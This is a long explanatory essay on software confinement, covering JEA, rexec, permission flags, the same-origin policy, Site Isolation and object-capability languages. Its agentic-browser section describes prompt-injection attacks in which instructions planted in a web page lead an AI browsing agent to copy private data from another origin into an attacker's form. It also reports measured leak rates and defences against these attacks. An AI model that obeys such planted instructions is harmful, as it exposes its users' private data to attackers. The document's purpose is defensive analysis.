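The role makes one cmdlet available, with one parameter of its own, and `Dns` is the only value that parameter accepts. The administrator saves the file as `DnsRestart.psrc`. A separate configuration file specifies who gets the role and how the session runs:

```
SessionType         = 'RestrictedRemoteServer'
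RunAsVirtualAccount = $true
TranscriptDirectory = 'C:\Transcripts'
RoleDefinitions     = @{
    'CONTOSO\DnsOperators' = @{ RoleCapabilities = 'DnsRestart' }
}
```

Once the administrator has registered this configuration on the server under the name `DnsRestart`, an operator called Alice can connect and restart the service:

```
Enter-PSSession -ComputerName SERVER01 -ConfigurationName DnsRestart
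Restart-Service -Name Dns
```

If she tries to restart the printing service instead, the command fails because that service's name is not in the role file. She also can't list the server's files or store a value in a variable.

Alice does not need an administrator's account because JEA runs her commands under a virtual account, which Windows creates for her session and removes afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Create a session configuration file to register a JEA endpoint*, this account belongs by default to the computer's Administrators group, or on a domain controller to the more powerful Domain Admins group. Her commands therefore run with far more authority than they need, and only the role file prevents her from using the rest. An administrator can put the virtual account in less powerful groups if the job allows it, according to Microsoft's *JEA Session Configurations*.

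The configuration also tells JEA to keep a transcript. In the format shown in Microsoft's *Auditing and Reporting on JEA*, the main lines for this session would be:

```
Username: CONTOSO\Alice
RunAs User: WinRM Virtual Users\WinRM VA_1_CONTOSO_Alice
CommandInvocation(Restart-Service): "Restart-Service"
ParameterBinding(Restart-Service): name="Name"; value="Dns"
```

The transcript records both Alice and the virtual account. Other programs' logs usually name only the virtual account, so an investigator would have to match them against the transcript to find out who gave the command.

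### How one command can undo the limit

A role file limits which commands people can run, but some commands can do much more than their names suggest. Suppose a company wants an operator to be able to list the folders that a server shares over the network. The command `net share` does this, so an administrator might add `net.exe` to the role. But `net.exe` can also add people to the Administrators group, so the operator could use it to become a full administrator and would then no longer need JEA. Microsoft recommends the cmdlet `Get-SmbShare` instead, which also lists shared folders but has a much narrower scope.

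Commands that start programs or create scheduled tasks are equally risky, because they let the operator run any code with the virtual account's authority. `sudo` has the same weakness when an administrator allows an editor that can open a shell. Even Microsoft found safe roles hard to write. According to The Register's *Security bod to MSFT* (2016), the security researcher Matt Weeks reported that every example role he had found from the company let users gain full control of a system. He added that JEA could be a real barrier if administrators wrote the roles carefully.

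Instead of giving operators a risky command, an administrator can give them a custom function that does only part of what the command does. The code inside the function runs without JEA's language limits, so it can reach files and use commands that the operator cannot. The function must therefore not run the operator's input as code.

Roles that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, because JEA gives someone with several roles the most permissive combination. If one role includes the command for deleting items and another includes access to the file system, a person with both may be able to delete any file on the server. An administrator can use JEA to list all the commands a particular user will get, but still has to recognise which combinations are dangerous.

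JEA restricts only what happens in its own session. By default, even someone with an ordinary account can sign in to a Windows machine directly and open a normal PowerShell session, as Microsoft's *Using JEA* warns. That session has only the person's own rights, but it lets them browse files. An organisation that wants to prevent this has to block the account from signing in locally.

### Restricted languages elsewhere

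Python once had a module named `rexec` for running untrusted code inside a trusted program. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes the idea as a "padded cell", where untrusted code could reach the system only through functions that the trusted program provided. The module kept lists of safe operations, so code in the cell could, for example, import the mathematics module and get the names of the files in a folder. The module replaced Python's usual function for opening files with one that, by default, could only read them. A web browser called Grail used `rexec` to run Python applets.

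Python's *rexec* shows how easily code could escape such a cell. Python can save a compiled version of a program to load it faster. If the cell accepted compiled files, an attacker could escape by putting a forged one anywhere on the disk. A programmer who wanted to allow writing only in the folder `/tmp` also had to watch for file names containing `..`, which refers to the folder above. The example in the documentation refuses such names, including some harmless ones, because a more complicated check might hide a security hole.

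Python's developers disabled `rexec` in version 2.3, in 2003, because of security holes they could not readily fix, and later removed it from Python 3. Python lets a program inspect and change much of itself while it runs, so code with access to one ordinary object could often reach functions that `rexec` was meant to hide. The module also lacked maintainers, according to Reifschneider, in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, a warning to developers of the PostgreSQL database. PostgreSQL had relied on `rexec` to restrict Python code that ran inside the database, so its developers had to deal with the loss at short notice.

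Microsoft's .NET had a more elaborate system called Code Access Security. It gave each component permissions based on evidence such as its origin, and it checked the whole chain of callers before a sensitive operation, much as Java did. Microsoft's *Code Access Security Policy Compatibility and Migration* now advises against using Code Access Security as a security boundary for partly trusted code, especially code of unknown origin.

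The system has no effect in .NET 5 and later. If an old program demands that its callers have a permission, the demand now always succeeds, according to Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003*. If the program tries to deny a permission, .NET ignores the attempt. The compiler warns programmers who use these features, but if they suppress the warning, their program may appear to restrict its components without doing so.

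Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a module called `vm` that runs code with a separate set of global variables. This keeps that code and the main program from interfering with each other's variables by accident, but it does not take away any of the process's authority. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and that nobody should use it for untrusted code. Older documentation called this a "sandbox" while stating that the word did not imply any security guarantee.

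### Permission flags in Deno and Node

Deno and Node.js now let the person who starts a program limit its access to files and the network. Deno applies these limits by default. *deno security model permissions and sandboxing* shows a program that tries to read `config.json` and stops with an error message naming the missing permission and the option that grants it. Node.js gives a program its user's full authority unless the user adds the `--permission` option. Node.js added this option in version 20 and labelled it experimental until version 22.13.

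For example, Mintlify's copy of the Node.js documentation gives this command:

```
node --permission --allow-fs-read=/app --allow-fs-write=/tmp index.js
```

The program can read files in `/app` and write files in `/tmp`. It cannot use the network or start other programs. If a mistake in its code would delete the user's photographs, Node.js should block the deletion.

Permission flags are simpler than `rexec` or Code Access Security because they apply to a whole process. The older systems tried to give different rights to two pieces of code that ran in the same process and shared its memory and libraries. They had to guard every path between the two, and each new library function could open another. Permission flags give a program and its libraries the same rights, so they don't have to guard those paths. The checks apply where the process requests access to something outside itself, such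 as a file. Python's advice to people who could no longer rely on `rexec` was to consider running the code in a separate process.

A drawback of this simplicity is that if a program needs network access to send data, every library it uses gets that access too. A malicious library could send the data somewhere else unless the user has also limited the addresses the program may contact.

The developers of Node.js also promise less than the designers of the older systems did. They call the permission model a "seat belt" for trusted code, the same comparison Holmes made in 2008, and warn that malicious code can get around it. Their policy is to trust any code that someone asks Node.js to run. The flags therefore protect against accidents, and a user who wants to run a stranger's program needs a limit enforced from outside Node.js.

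### The source, the language and the task

Execution policy restricts scripts by their source. The milder setting, `RemoteSigned`, places little burden on users because it requires a signature only on scripts from the internet. `AllSigned` is more of a burden because users have to sign even short scripts they wrote for themselves. Neither policy limits what a script can do after it starts.

Constrained Language Mode restricts which PowerShell features code can use, and the application control policy behind it restricts where code can come from. Together they make it much harder to run unapproved code, but many advanced scripts stop working until someone reviews and approves them. Programmers lose more than administrators, since they can no longer define new types or connect to another PowerShell session to debug it. The mode may make little difference to someone who mostly types standard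 commands.

JEA is the only one of the three that limits the task, and it takes the most work to set up. Microsoft advises administrators to survey staff and read logs to find out which commands people use, then test the resulting list with those staff. Users also lose the conveniences of a scripting language. For example, they cannot save a virtual machine in a variable and start it on the next line, so they have to combine the two steps into one command.

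PowerShell can restore some of this through a feature called implicit remoting, which creates stand-ins for the server's permitted commands on the user's own computer. The user can write scripts there with variables and loops. Whenever a script calls a stand-in, PowerShell sends that command to the server, where JEA checks it. Nobody can list in advance what scripts will need, but these scripts run with the user's ordinary rights, and the powerful account on the server runs only the commands in the role file.

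This works well for jobs made up of known operations, however the user combines them. Restarting a service is such a job, but finding out why a server failed may not be, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An operator who needs an unlisted command has to ask an administrator to add it or run it.

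## Confining code by its source: the browser's same-origin model

JEA works when an administrator knows which staff will connect and what they need to do, but a web browser has no such administrator. It runs programs, mostly written in JavaScript, from every website its user visits, without checking who wrote them or whether they are safe. This is tolerable mainly because of the same-origin policy, which lets a website's code use that site's data but generally stops it from reading data from other sites.

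### What counts as the same origin

An origin has three parts. The scheme is the `http` or `https` at the start of an address, the host is the name of the machine, and the port is a number that identifies a service on that machine. Under the internet standard on the subject, *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts match. Most addresses leave out the port, so the browser assumes 80 for `http` and 443 for `https`.

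Suppose a script is running on the page `https://shop.example.com/cart`. The table compares that address with four others.

| Other address | Same origin? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `https://shop.example.com/account/orders` | Yes | Only the path differs, and the path does not count |
| `http://shop.example.com/cart` | No | The scheme differs, and so does the default port |
| `https://example.com/cart` | No | The host differs |
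| `https://shop.example.com:8443/cart` | No | The port differs |

The scheme matters because `http` pages are sent unencrypted, so someone who controls the network can alter them. If the two versions of the shop shared an origin, that person could use an altered `http` page to attack the encrypted version.

Origins ignore the path, which can cause trouble. Barth gives the example of a university where every student has a page under `https://example.edu/`. These pages share an origin, so a script on one student's page can access the others. The university can protect its grading system by giving it a separate host name. Barth describes the choice of the origin as the unit of isolation as partly a historical accident.

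### What the rule blocks and what it allows

When a browser requests a page, it attaches any cookies it holds for that site. Websites use these small pieces of data to recognise logged-in users. If a script on a malicious page could request the user's webmail and read the reply, it would therefore get the user's own inbox. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* gives this as the reason for the rule. The browser may send the request, but it does not let the script read the reply.

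Browsers generally let a page send information to another origin, for example by linking to another site or submitting a form to it. W3C's *Same-Origin Policy* points out that a ban on sending would also ban links between sites, without which there would be no web. The details vary between browser features, so W3C says there is "no single same-origin policy".

Pages can also embed material from other origins. An embedded image gets no authority, and a page displayed in a frame stays separate from the page around it, but a script runs with the authority of the page that includes it. A shop that loads an advertising company's script therefore lets that company's code read everything on the shop's page. A site can also let particular origins read its data.

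### The sandbox beneath the rule

The same-origin policy is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In 2008, Firefox and Safari, in their typical configurations, each still ran as a single program with the user's full authority, so a bug in their image-decoding code could let a malicious website read the user's files or install software.

Google's Chrome, released that year, had two main parts, which Barth, Jackson and Reis call the browser kernel and the rendering engine in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. The kernel handled files, the network and saved passwords. The rendering engine interpreted web pages and ran their scripts inside a sandbox, which was built on a restricted Windows access token that failed almost every permission check. The engine could fetch a page or save a file only through the kernel.

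To upload a file, the user picked it in a dialog box that the kernel displayed. The kernel treated that choice as permission to upload the file and did not ask again. The kernel saved downloads to a designated folder and refused certain dangerous file names.

Barth and colleagues, who worked on Chrome, checked how much its sandbox would have helped other browsers. Over the year to July 2008, the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari fixed 54 flaws that let attackers run their own code. Of these, 38 were in components that Chrome put in its sandbox, so an attacker would also have needed a way out of the sandbox. Barth and colleagues accept that counting flaws is an imperfect measure, but in almost every case it was obvious which component a flaw belonged to.

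A flaw in Chrome showed the value and limits of the design. Before the first public release, the team learned that a library for reading XML let a page load content from any address. When they tried to use it to read a file on the user's disk, the kernel blocked them. But they could still read pages from other websites, because the kernel relied on the rendering engine to enforce the same-origin policy. An attacker who took over the engine could obtain the cookies and saved passwords for every site. Plugins were another gap because they ran outside the sandbox by default.

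### Site Isolation

By the late 2010s, attackers were increasingly using bugs in rendering engines to steal data from other websites. In January 2018, researchers published two attacks on processors, Spectre and Meltdown. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. Wrong predictions leave traces that a program can use to work out data it should not be able to read. Researchers showed that a script on a web page could read the memory of its own process this way, even if the browser had no bugs. If a page from the user's bank was in the same process, the script could read that page's data too.

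Because the attacks relied on timing, browser makers first made their clocks less precise. They also changed how they compiled JavaScript. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that neither was enough, because attackers could build other clocks, and the compiler changes slowed some programs by up to 15% without stopping every version of the attack. Chrome therefore put each website in its own process, so that a process running a malicious script would contain little worth stealing. A frame inside a page also gets a separate process if it comes from another site.

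A "site" here means the scheme and the registered domain, which is broader than an origin. `https://mail.example.com` and `https://shop.example.com` therefore belong to one site and may share a process. Chrome's developers chose the larger unit because an old feature lets pages on related hosts merge their origins while running, and up to 13.4% of page loads used it. As a result, Site Isolation does not stop attacks between two origins on the same site. It also does not hide images and scripts, because pages may embed them from anywhere.

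Reis and colleagues measured the cost in October 2018 by comparing equal-sized groups of Chrome's desktop users with and without Site Isolation:

- **Memory.** Chrome used 9–13% more in total.
- **Processes.** The median number of rendering processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2.
- **Loading.** The time until a page showed its first content increased by at most 2.25%. At the 25th percentile, it went from 457 to 467 milliseconds.
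- **Going back or forward.** This suffered most, with an increase of 28% at the 25th percentile, from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

These are Google's figures for its own product, but they come from real users' browsing, which is better evidence than a laboratory test. In tests with only one page open, memory use rose by as much as 89%. Google had already decided that the protection was worth the overhead. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* records that Site Isolation became the default for all sites in desktop Chrome 67, and for sites that users log into in Chrome 77 on Android.

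### Why this succeeded

People open web pages from strangers far more readily than they would run strangers' program files. Several features of the web help explain why browsers could make opening those pages reasonably safe.

Code on the web arrives with an identifiable source. The browser has the address each page came from, so it doesn't need to ask the user. ActiveX signatures also identified a source, but Internet Explorer used them only to decide whether to install a control. A browser uses the origin to decide which data the code may read, which works because the data has an origin too. A tax return on an ordinary disk isn't marked as belonging to one program, so knowing who wrote a shell script would not determine which files it should be allowed to access. The address can also be a poor guide to who wrote the code, since a page may include scripts from elsewhere, and an attacker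 who injects a script into a legitimate page gets that page's authority.

Web pages also never had general access to the user's files, so browser makers did not have to take it away. Chrome's 2008 sandbox denied the rendering engine authority that legitimate pages had never used, and the browser passed 99% of more than 10,000 compatibility tests. Fedora's developers had a much harder time trying to confine programs that people already used freely.

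Browser makers found it hard to remove powers that pages already had, which fits this explanation. The feature for merging origins kept Site Isolation from isolating individual origins. Several research browsers had separated pages more strictly, but according to Barth and colleagues they could not display many existing websites. This explanation is probably the most important of the reasons, because it accounts for both what browser makers restricted and what they failed to restrict.

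When a page needs a file, the user picks it in a dialog box. The page gets only that file, even if it tricked the user into choosing the wrong one. Without a way to share chosen files, a sandbox can be very inconvenient. One VMware product ran Firefox in a virtual machine that had no access to the user's files, so users could not upload files even when they wanted to. A file dialog suits jobs that involve a few files, but it would be tedious for a tool that searches a programmer's whole disk. The browser also cannot control what a website does with a file after receiving it.

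Finally, a few companies make the browsers that most people use. Google could turn on Site Isolation for its users while asking very few websites to change. Mozilla started a similar project for Firefox in April 2018 and was introducing it three years later, according to The Hacker News (2021). Microsoft alone controlled Office, but it long avoided blocking macros by default because its customers relied on them, so control of a platform is not enough by itself. Browser makers could act together mainly when their changes broke little.

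### Request forgery and browser extensions

Because pages may send requests to other origins, a malicious page can misuse the user's logins even though it cannot read the replies. Suppose someone is logged in to a bank that has taken no precautions, and then visits an attacker's page. The page contains a hidden form, already filled in with a payment to the attacker, and a script that submits it to the bank. The browser attaches the user's cookie, so the bank receives what looks like an order from its customer.

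Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. The browser is a confused deputy, because it uses the customer's authority at the bank to carry out the attacker's instruction. This is possible because cookies are ambient authority. The browser attaches them based on where a request is going, regardless of which page triggered it.

The bank can defend itself by putting a secret random number in its forms and rejecting any request without it. The same-origin policy prevents the attacker's page from reading the bank's form and obtaining the number. Barth's standard also defines a label that identifies to the server which origin caused a request. Both defences rely on each website's programmers to implement them, much as Unix relied on programmers to make set-user-ID programs check who had started them.

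Chrome now withholds many cookies when one site submits a form to another, but removing cookies cannot solve the whole problem. A browser's position on a network is also a kind of ambient authority, as the technical blog Educated Guesswork notes. A server inside a company may answer anyone who can reach it, and an employee's browser can reach it when an outsider cannot.

Browser extensions, such as ad blockers and password managers, avoid the same-origin policy more directly. An ad blocker has to work on any page the user opens, so users often give it access to every site. Its code can then read a message on one site and send it to another, even though the browser still keeps the two sites apart. Users have to trust the extension's publisher, as they do with extensions for code editors.

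### An agent with the user's logins

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but leaves people free to move data themselves. Someone can copy an account number from a bank's website and paste it into an email, and the browser allows it on the assumption that they meant to. An AI agent in a browser reads, clicks and types much as a person does, often on sites where the user is already logged in. If the agent follows a prompt injection, the attacker can make it carry data from one site to another.

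*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes an attack of this kind. The user visits a malicious page that displays a page from another origin in a frame, and asks the agent for a summary. Text on the malicious page instructs the agent to include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. A script on the outer page could not have read the frame, but the agent can. Many sensitive sites refuse to appear in frames, so the reverse attack, in which a malicious advertisement steals from the page around it, may be more realistic.

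Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026. In four of them, the agent could read frames from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. The researchers demonstrated data theft only on Atlas, and its maker, OpenAI, declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection. The other three agents refused to follow instructions on a page, but the researchers had tried only a simple request. A refusal by the model is also much weaker protection than a browser that never gives the model the data.

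Roesner and Kohlbrenner were most worried about Claude for Chrome, an extension that had access to every site and could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. The products with the strongest protection, such as Firefox's AI mode, gave their agents little information about the page and no way to interact with it.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak data. In the main test, an agent first handled private information on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy. It then visited a second site that contained planted instructions to post that information. Most of the pages were imitations of real websites.

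With the open-source browser BrowserOS and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the simpler form of attack succeeded in 3–42% of runs on an imitation of Reddit, depending on the kind of data. On an imitation of Google Forms, it succeeded in every run for nine of the ten kinds. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, with only three runs for each combination of sites. OpenAI has since released newer models, so today's rates may differ.

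When Wang and colleagues removed the planted text, agents that visited the two sites one after the other leaked nothing. But in another test, also without an attacker, the private page appeared in a frame on the second site, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in one of that site's text boxes. BrowserOS copied private data into the box every time.

### Google's limits on origins

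In December 2025, Google published a plan for agents in Chrome, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The plan acknowledges that a hijacked agent could undo Site Isolation if it were unrestricted. It therefore gives each task two lists of origins, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read pages from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on pages from origins on the second. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model.

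Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe site could go on the first list and the grocery shop on the second. If the recipe page contained a prompt injection, the agent could not open the user's webmail unless something added that origin to a list. A separate "gating function" decides which origins are relevant, and Google keeps untrusted web content away from this function so that a page cannot influence it directly.

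The lists do not prevent every leak, since the agent in the recipe example could still send the shop anything it had read. Chrome therefore also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives a description of each proposed action but not the web page, and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. The agent also asks the user before visiting certain sensitive sites or signing in with a saved password, and tries to ask before making a purchase or sending a message.

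The first version tracked only the second list, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Gemini could read frames from other origins. They also noted that Google had not explained how Chrome judges whether an origin is relevant, or how well that judgement withstands malicious input. Even if the browser enforces a list strictly, a model may put the wrong sites on it.

Callahan reports on the news site Forkast that in August 2026 the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks that hijacked five browser agents, including Gemini, through instructions hidden in web pages. Such attacks are why Chrome cannot rely on the model to resist hijacking. They do not by themselves show that Origin Sets failed, because Origin Sets are meant to limit the damage after an agent is hijacked.

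### Whether the origin is the right unit for agents

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built a version of this called SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, keeps the labels as the agent processes the data, and asks the user before the agent writes data to a different origin. SOPGuard stopped every leak in their tests and made BrowserOS 2–6% slower.

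Zverev, Kim and colleagues argue in *SPIDES* (2026) that such a rule is too weak because one origin can contain both private and public material. For example, an agent can post a customer's address in a public review on the same shop's website without crossing an origin. They also consider the rule too strict, because many useful tasks cross origins, such as collecting laptop prices from several shops in an online notebook.

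Their own system, SPIDES, relies on website operators to label the parts of each page. A shop would mark customer reviews as untrusted and the user's saved card as private. SPIDES hides both from the agent at first. If the agent asks to see a review, it needs the user's approval from then on for any action that might use the user's account.

Zverev and colleagues tested both systems on 28 imitation websites with 56 attacks. SPIDES blocked every attack, while 53–73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. Whenever the model had read untrusted text, the test let the attacker dictate its response. This makes it a good test of what the surrounding software can guarantee if the model fails completely, but the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in real use.

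To provide this protection, SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed a user who always answered correctly, but experience with Office macros suggests that real users would not. Website operators would also have to add the labels and keep them accurate, whereas Site Isolation needed almost nothing from them. If a site on the user's trusted list has no labels, SPIDES treats everything on it as trustworthy and public.

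## Handing code only the authority it needs: object-capability languages

A script that a shop includes in its web page gets as much authority there as the shop's own code. Object-capability languages allow finer distinctions, because a piece of code can use a file, a network connection or another piece of code only if it has a reference to that resource.

### The rules

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities, unforgeable references that carry the right to use what they name, for operating systems in 1965, long before Shill. Many programming languages already have something close to them. Programs in these languages consist of objects, which combine data with operations called methods, and one object uses another by calling its methods through a reference. An object-capability language makes such references the only way to reach anything.

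Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, sets out how an object can get a reference:

- **Initial grant.** The object has the reference from the start, either because the program began that way or because the object's creator supplied it.
- **Creation.** The object creates a new one and gets the first reference to it.
- **Introduction.** A third object, which already has references to both, passes one of them to the other.

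The language must also prevent code from forging references. C++ does not, because a program can turn a number into a memory address and use whatever is there. The language can't offer global authority, such as a built-in function that lets any code open any file by name. It can't even allow a variable that all code can change, as ordinary Java does, because two objects could use it to exchange references without an introduction.

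These rules make it possible to work out the limits of a program's authority by tracing references. If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, they can never become connected, because no object can reach both groups to pass a reference between them.

### A file instead of a file name

Suppose a program uses a stranger's function to count the words in an essay. In an ordinary language, the function might take a file name:

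```
function countWords(fileName) {
  return readFile(fileName).split(' ').length;
}
countWords('essay.txt');
```

To do this, `countWords` needs access to `readFile`, which can open any file the user can open. A malicious version could read the user's passwords as well. In an object-capability language, the caller passes a read-only reference to one file instead:

```
function readOnly(file) {
  return harden({ read: () => file.read() });
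}
function countWords(file) {
  return file.read().split(' ').length;
}
countWords(readOnly(essay));
```

Here `essay` is the caller's reference to the file, which allows reading and writing. The caller's function `readOnly` makes a new object with a single method, `read`, and `harden` prevents anyone from altering that object. `countWords` cannot change the essay, because the object it receives has no method for writing and keeps the original reference hidden. It can't open a second file either, because it has nothing that can open a file by name, but it could still return the wrong number.

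With capabilities, a customer of Hardy's compiler would pass it a reference to the debugging file, and the compiler would have its own reference to the statistics file. A customer with no reference to the billing file, BILL, could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model stops people from writing bad programs, and a careless programmer could still send debugging output to the statistics file. But the programmer could specify which authority each write should use, which Tymshare's programmers originally could not do.

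### Weaker references and revocation

Attenuation means passing on a weaker reference than one's own, as `readOnly` does. A similar function could reveal only the first page of a file, or allow additions but no deletions. Programmers can write these limits themselves, without asking the language's designers or an administrator to define a new kind of permission.

A plain capability gives its holder permanent access. To make access temporary, a programmer can use a forwarding object, a technique David Redell described in 1974. A simple version for reading a file looks like this:

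```
function makeRevocable(file) {
  let enabled = true;
  const forwarder = harden({
    read: () => {
      if (!enabled) throw Error('revoked');
      return file.read();
    }
  });
  const revoke = () => { enabled = false; };
  return [forwarder, revoke];
}
```

Suppose Alice's code gives the forwarder to Bob's code and keeps `revoke`. Bob's code can read the file until Alice's code calls `revoke`, after which every attempt fails. If Bob's code has passed the forwarder to Ted's code, Ted's code loses access too. Both can still keep any data they have already read.

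This version would not be enough if Alice lent Bob a folder, because the folder's methods might return references to the files inside it, and Bob could keep using those after Alice revoked the folder. Miller's solution is a "membrane", which puts a forwarder around every reference that passes through it in either direction, so that one command can disable all the forwarders.

On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter complained that Miller and colleagues answered objections to capabilities by adding extensions to the model. That complaint doesn't seem to apply to the forwarder, which is an ordinary object and needs no change to the language. However, Alice has to set up the forwarder before she shares the file, whereas an owner using an access control list can remove Bob's name at any time. The list also makes it easier to see who has access. Miller discusses a proposal to show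 a security officer everyone with permission to use a resource. Bob wouldn't appear, because he has permission to use only the forwarder.

### E

Miller's thesis presents E, a language that follows these rules and extends them across a network, using cryptography to protect references between machines. The company Electric Communities had built E's predecessor, Original-E, and used it to make a shared virtual world.

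Miller claims that programs can become safer without losing useful features. In E, the caller supplies access as part of each request, "just-in-time, not excess authority just-in-case", so nobody has to list a program's permissions before it starts.

Miller also claims that the effects of limits at different levels multiply. He imagines an email program, CapMail, running on a desktop that gives it only part of the user's authority. CapMail's startup code divides that authority among the program's modules, so its mathematics library never gets access to the address book. The modules do the same with the objects inside them. If each of three levels halved the authority open to abuse, only an eighth would remain. In practice one flaw might defeat several levels, and Miller acknowledges he does not know how to measure the reduction.

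Miller's boldest claim is that systems built this way would be "mostly immune to viruses and other malware". The evidence for this is limited to proofs of concept. His collaborator Marc Stiegler wrote CapDesk, a desktop for running E programs, and the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that could use a potentially malicious component to display pages. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the work and, by Miller's account, found many vulnerabilities. The rules give good reason to expect less damage from a bad component, provided that the language and the code that divides up the authority are sound, but a proof of concept cannot establish how such systems would fare against determined attackers.

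### Caja

Programmers had to learn a new language to use E. Google's Caja tried to apply the same principles to JavaScript, which websites already used. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Caja* that web applications generally removed scripts from content supplied by outsiders. This was safe, but it meant blogs and emails could not contain working programs.

Caja let a website include a stranger's widget, such as a small game or calendar, without trusting its author. A translator rewrote the widget's script so that it could not reach the page's global objects, and added checks to some of its operations. Caja also gave the widget a substitute document that covered only the widget's own part of the page, instead of the browser's real one. According to Google, several widgets could share a page and exchange objects but could not steal cookies or send the user to a phishing site.

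Caja took a lot of work to build and maintain because nobody had designed JavaScript or web pages to limit a script's authority. Its added checks slowed every script. It also had to imitate new JavaScript features on old browsers and filter HTML and CSS, the languages that describe a page's content and appearance. Its filters had to interpret a page exactly as the browser would.

Reid (2019), in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*, describes a failure of this kind. When Caja found a forbidden HTML element, it gave the element a harmless new name. But browsers treat the contents of some elements as plain text, and the new name made them interpret those contents as part of the page. Unfiltered material could therefore get through, which Reid called "a complete breach of the Caja DOM sandbox". (The DOM is the set of objects through which scripts read and change a page.)

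Google used Caja in Apps Script, which lets people write scripts for products such as Google Docs. The security researcher Michał Bentkowski found flaws in Caja that could have let attackers run their own scripts on the Google Docs and Developers sites, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool*. The Caja team also built a demonstration of widgets containing other widgets for Google Wave, a messaging and document service. Google cancelled Wave two days later, according to *Google Caja*, a team member's recollection.

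Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021 and stopped fixing its security flaws. It said that nobody had kept the project up to date with security research, and that its own engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities. It recommended another Google library, Closure, to people who used Caja for cleaning HTML and CSS. Closure does not replace Caja's main function, which was to run a stranger's script with limited authority.

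### Hardened JavaScript

As part of the work on Caja, Miller persuaded the committee that standardises JavaScript to add `Object.freeze`, which prevents changes to an object. The feature outlasted Caja, and because browsers now support it directly, later systems could do without much of Caja's code rewriting.

Hardened JavaScript protects the built-in objects that scripts on a page normally share, including one that defines what every array, or list, can do. Without this protection, a malicious library could replace the usual method for sorting arrays, and other scripts would then use its version. The main program first calls `lockdown()`, which freezes the built-in objects so that they can't be changed. It can then run other code in compartments. Each compartment has its own global variables and initially lacks the usual functions for reaching the network or the page, so the code inside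 can use only what the main program gives it.

*SES*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, claims that code in a new compartment cannot read files, use the network or measure time. Denying it a clock makes attacks such as Spectre harder. The code can still run forever or use up the computer's memory, and any script that runs before `lockdown()` must be trustworthy. Most existing JavaScript works, but some libraries fail because they assign to properties inherited from a frozen object. A small change usually fixes this. The documentation gives no measurements of speed.

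LavaMoat uses Hardened JavaScript to protect applications from the packages they depend on. A JavaScript application may have hundreds, and an attacker who takes over one can normally use all the application's authority. LavaMoat puts packages in separate compartments and lets each use only what a policy file allows. LavaMoat's *runtime environment* explains that the tool can generate this file and that developers can then edit it.

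Java's Security Manager also relied on lists of permissions, but developers had to find out for themselves what each library needed. LavaMoat identifies most of these needs automatically, and a library that does one job often needs a fixed set of privileges. LavaMoat's policy is most useful when a harmless package later becomes malicious, because if an update tries to use the network for the first time, no network function will be available to it. If the package was malicious from the start, the generated policy may allow whatever the attack needs, unless a developer notices.

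MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that runs in the browser, uses both tools for its add-ons, which it calls Snaps. Halltari and Obici explain in *MetaMask Snaps* that each Snap runs in a compartment inside an isolated frame and declares the permissions it requests. For example, MetaMask gives a Snap the function for contacting websites only if it has the network permission. Some permissions are still very dangerous. A malicious Snap with permission to retrieve the user's keys could steal their money.

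Halltari and Obici also found a flaw in a function that MetaMask gave to Snaps for sending requests to the wallet. The compartment worked, but the function checked each request before converting it to a standard format. A Snap could make the request change during the conversion and so propose a transaction without the necessary permission. MetaMask now checks the converted version.

Hardened JavaScript's own code did well in its early reviews. In June 2021, three engineers reviewed it for four weeks and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities. Agoric's *Purple Teaming* reports that a joint review with MetaMask found no way out of a compartment. Agoric helps develop Hardened JavaScript, but most of the reviewers' material is public. But in August 2023, the project disclosed a vulnerability that could let confined code steal information or run arbitrary code, depending on the main program,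 according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023). OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) lists its severity at 9.8 out of 10.

### WebAssembly's imports

WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that browsers and servers can run, applies a similar rule to larger units. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and declares what it needs from outside, such as a function for writing to a log. The program that loads the module, known as the host, supplies these imports. If the host supplies only the logging function, the module can calculate and write to the log but cannot open a file.

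Programmers can compile languages such as C and Rust to WebAssembly instead of adopting an object-capability language. But all the code in a module normally shares its memory and imports, so a malicious library compiled into the same module as the rest of a program can use everything the program can. An object-capability language could give the library less authority.

A module's list of imports is also a poor guide to its authority. An import called `open` might open files in one folder or anywhere on the disk, depending on how the host wrote it. WASI, a standard set of imports for tasks such as using files, lets the host limit which folders a program can reach, but somebody still has to choose them.

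### Who decides what to hand over?

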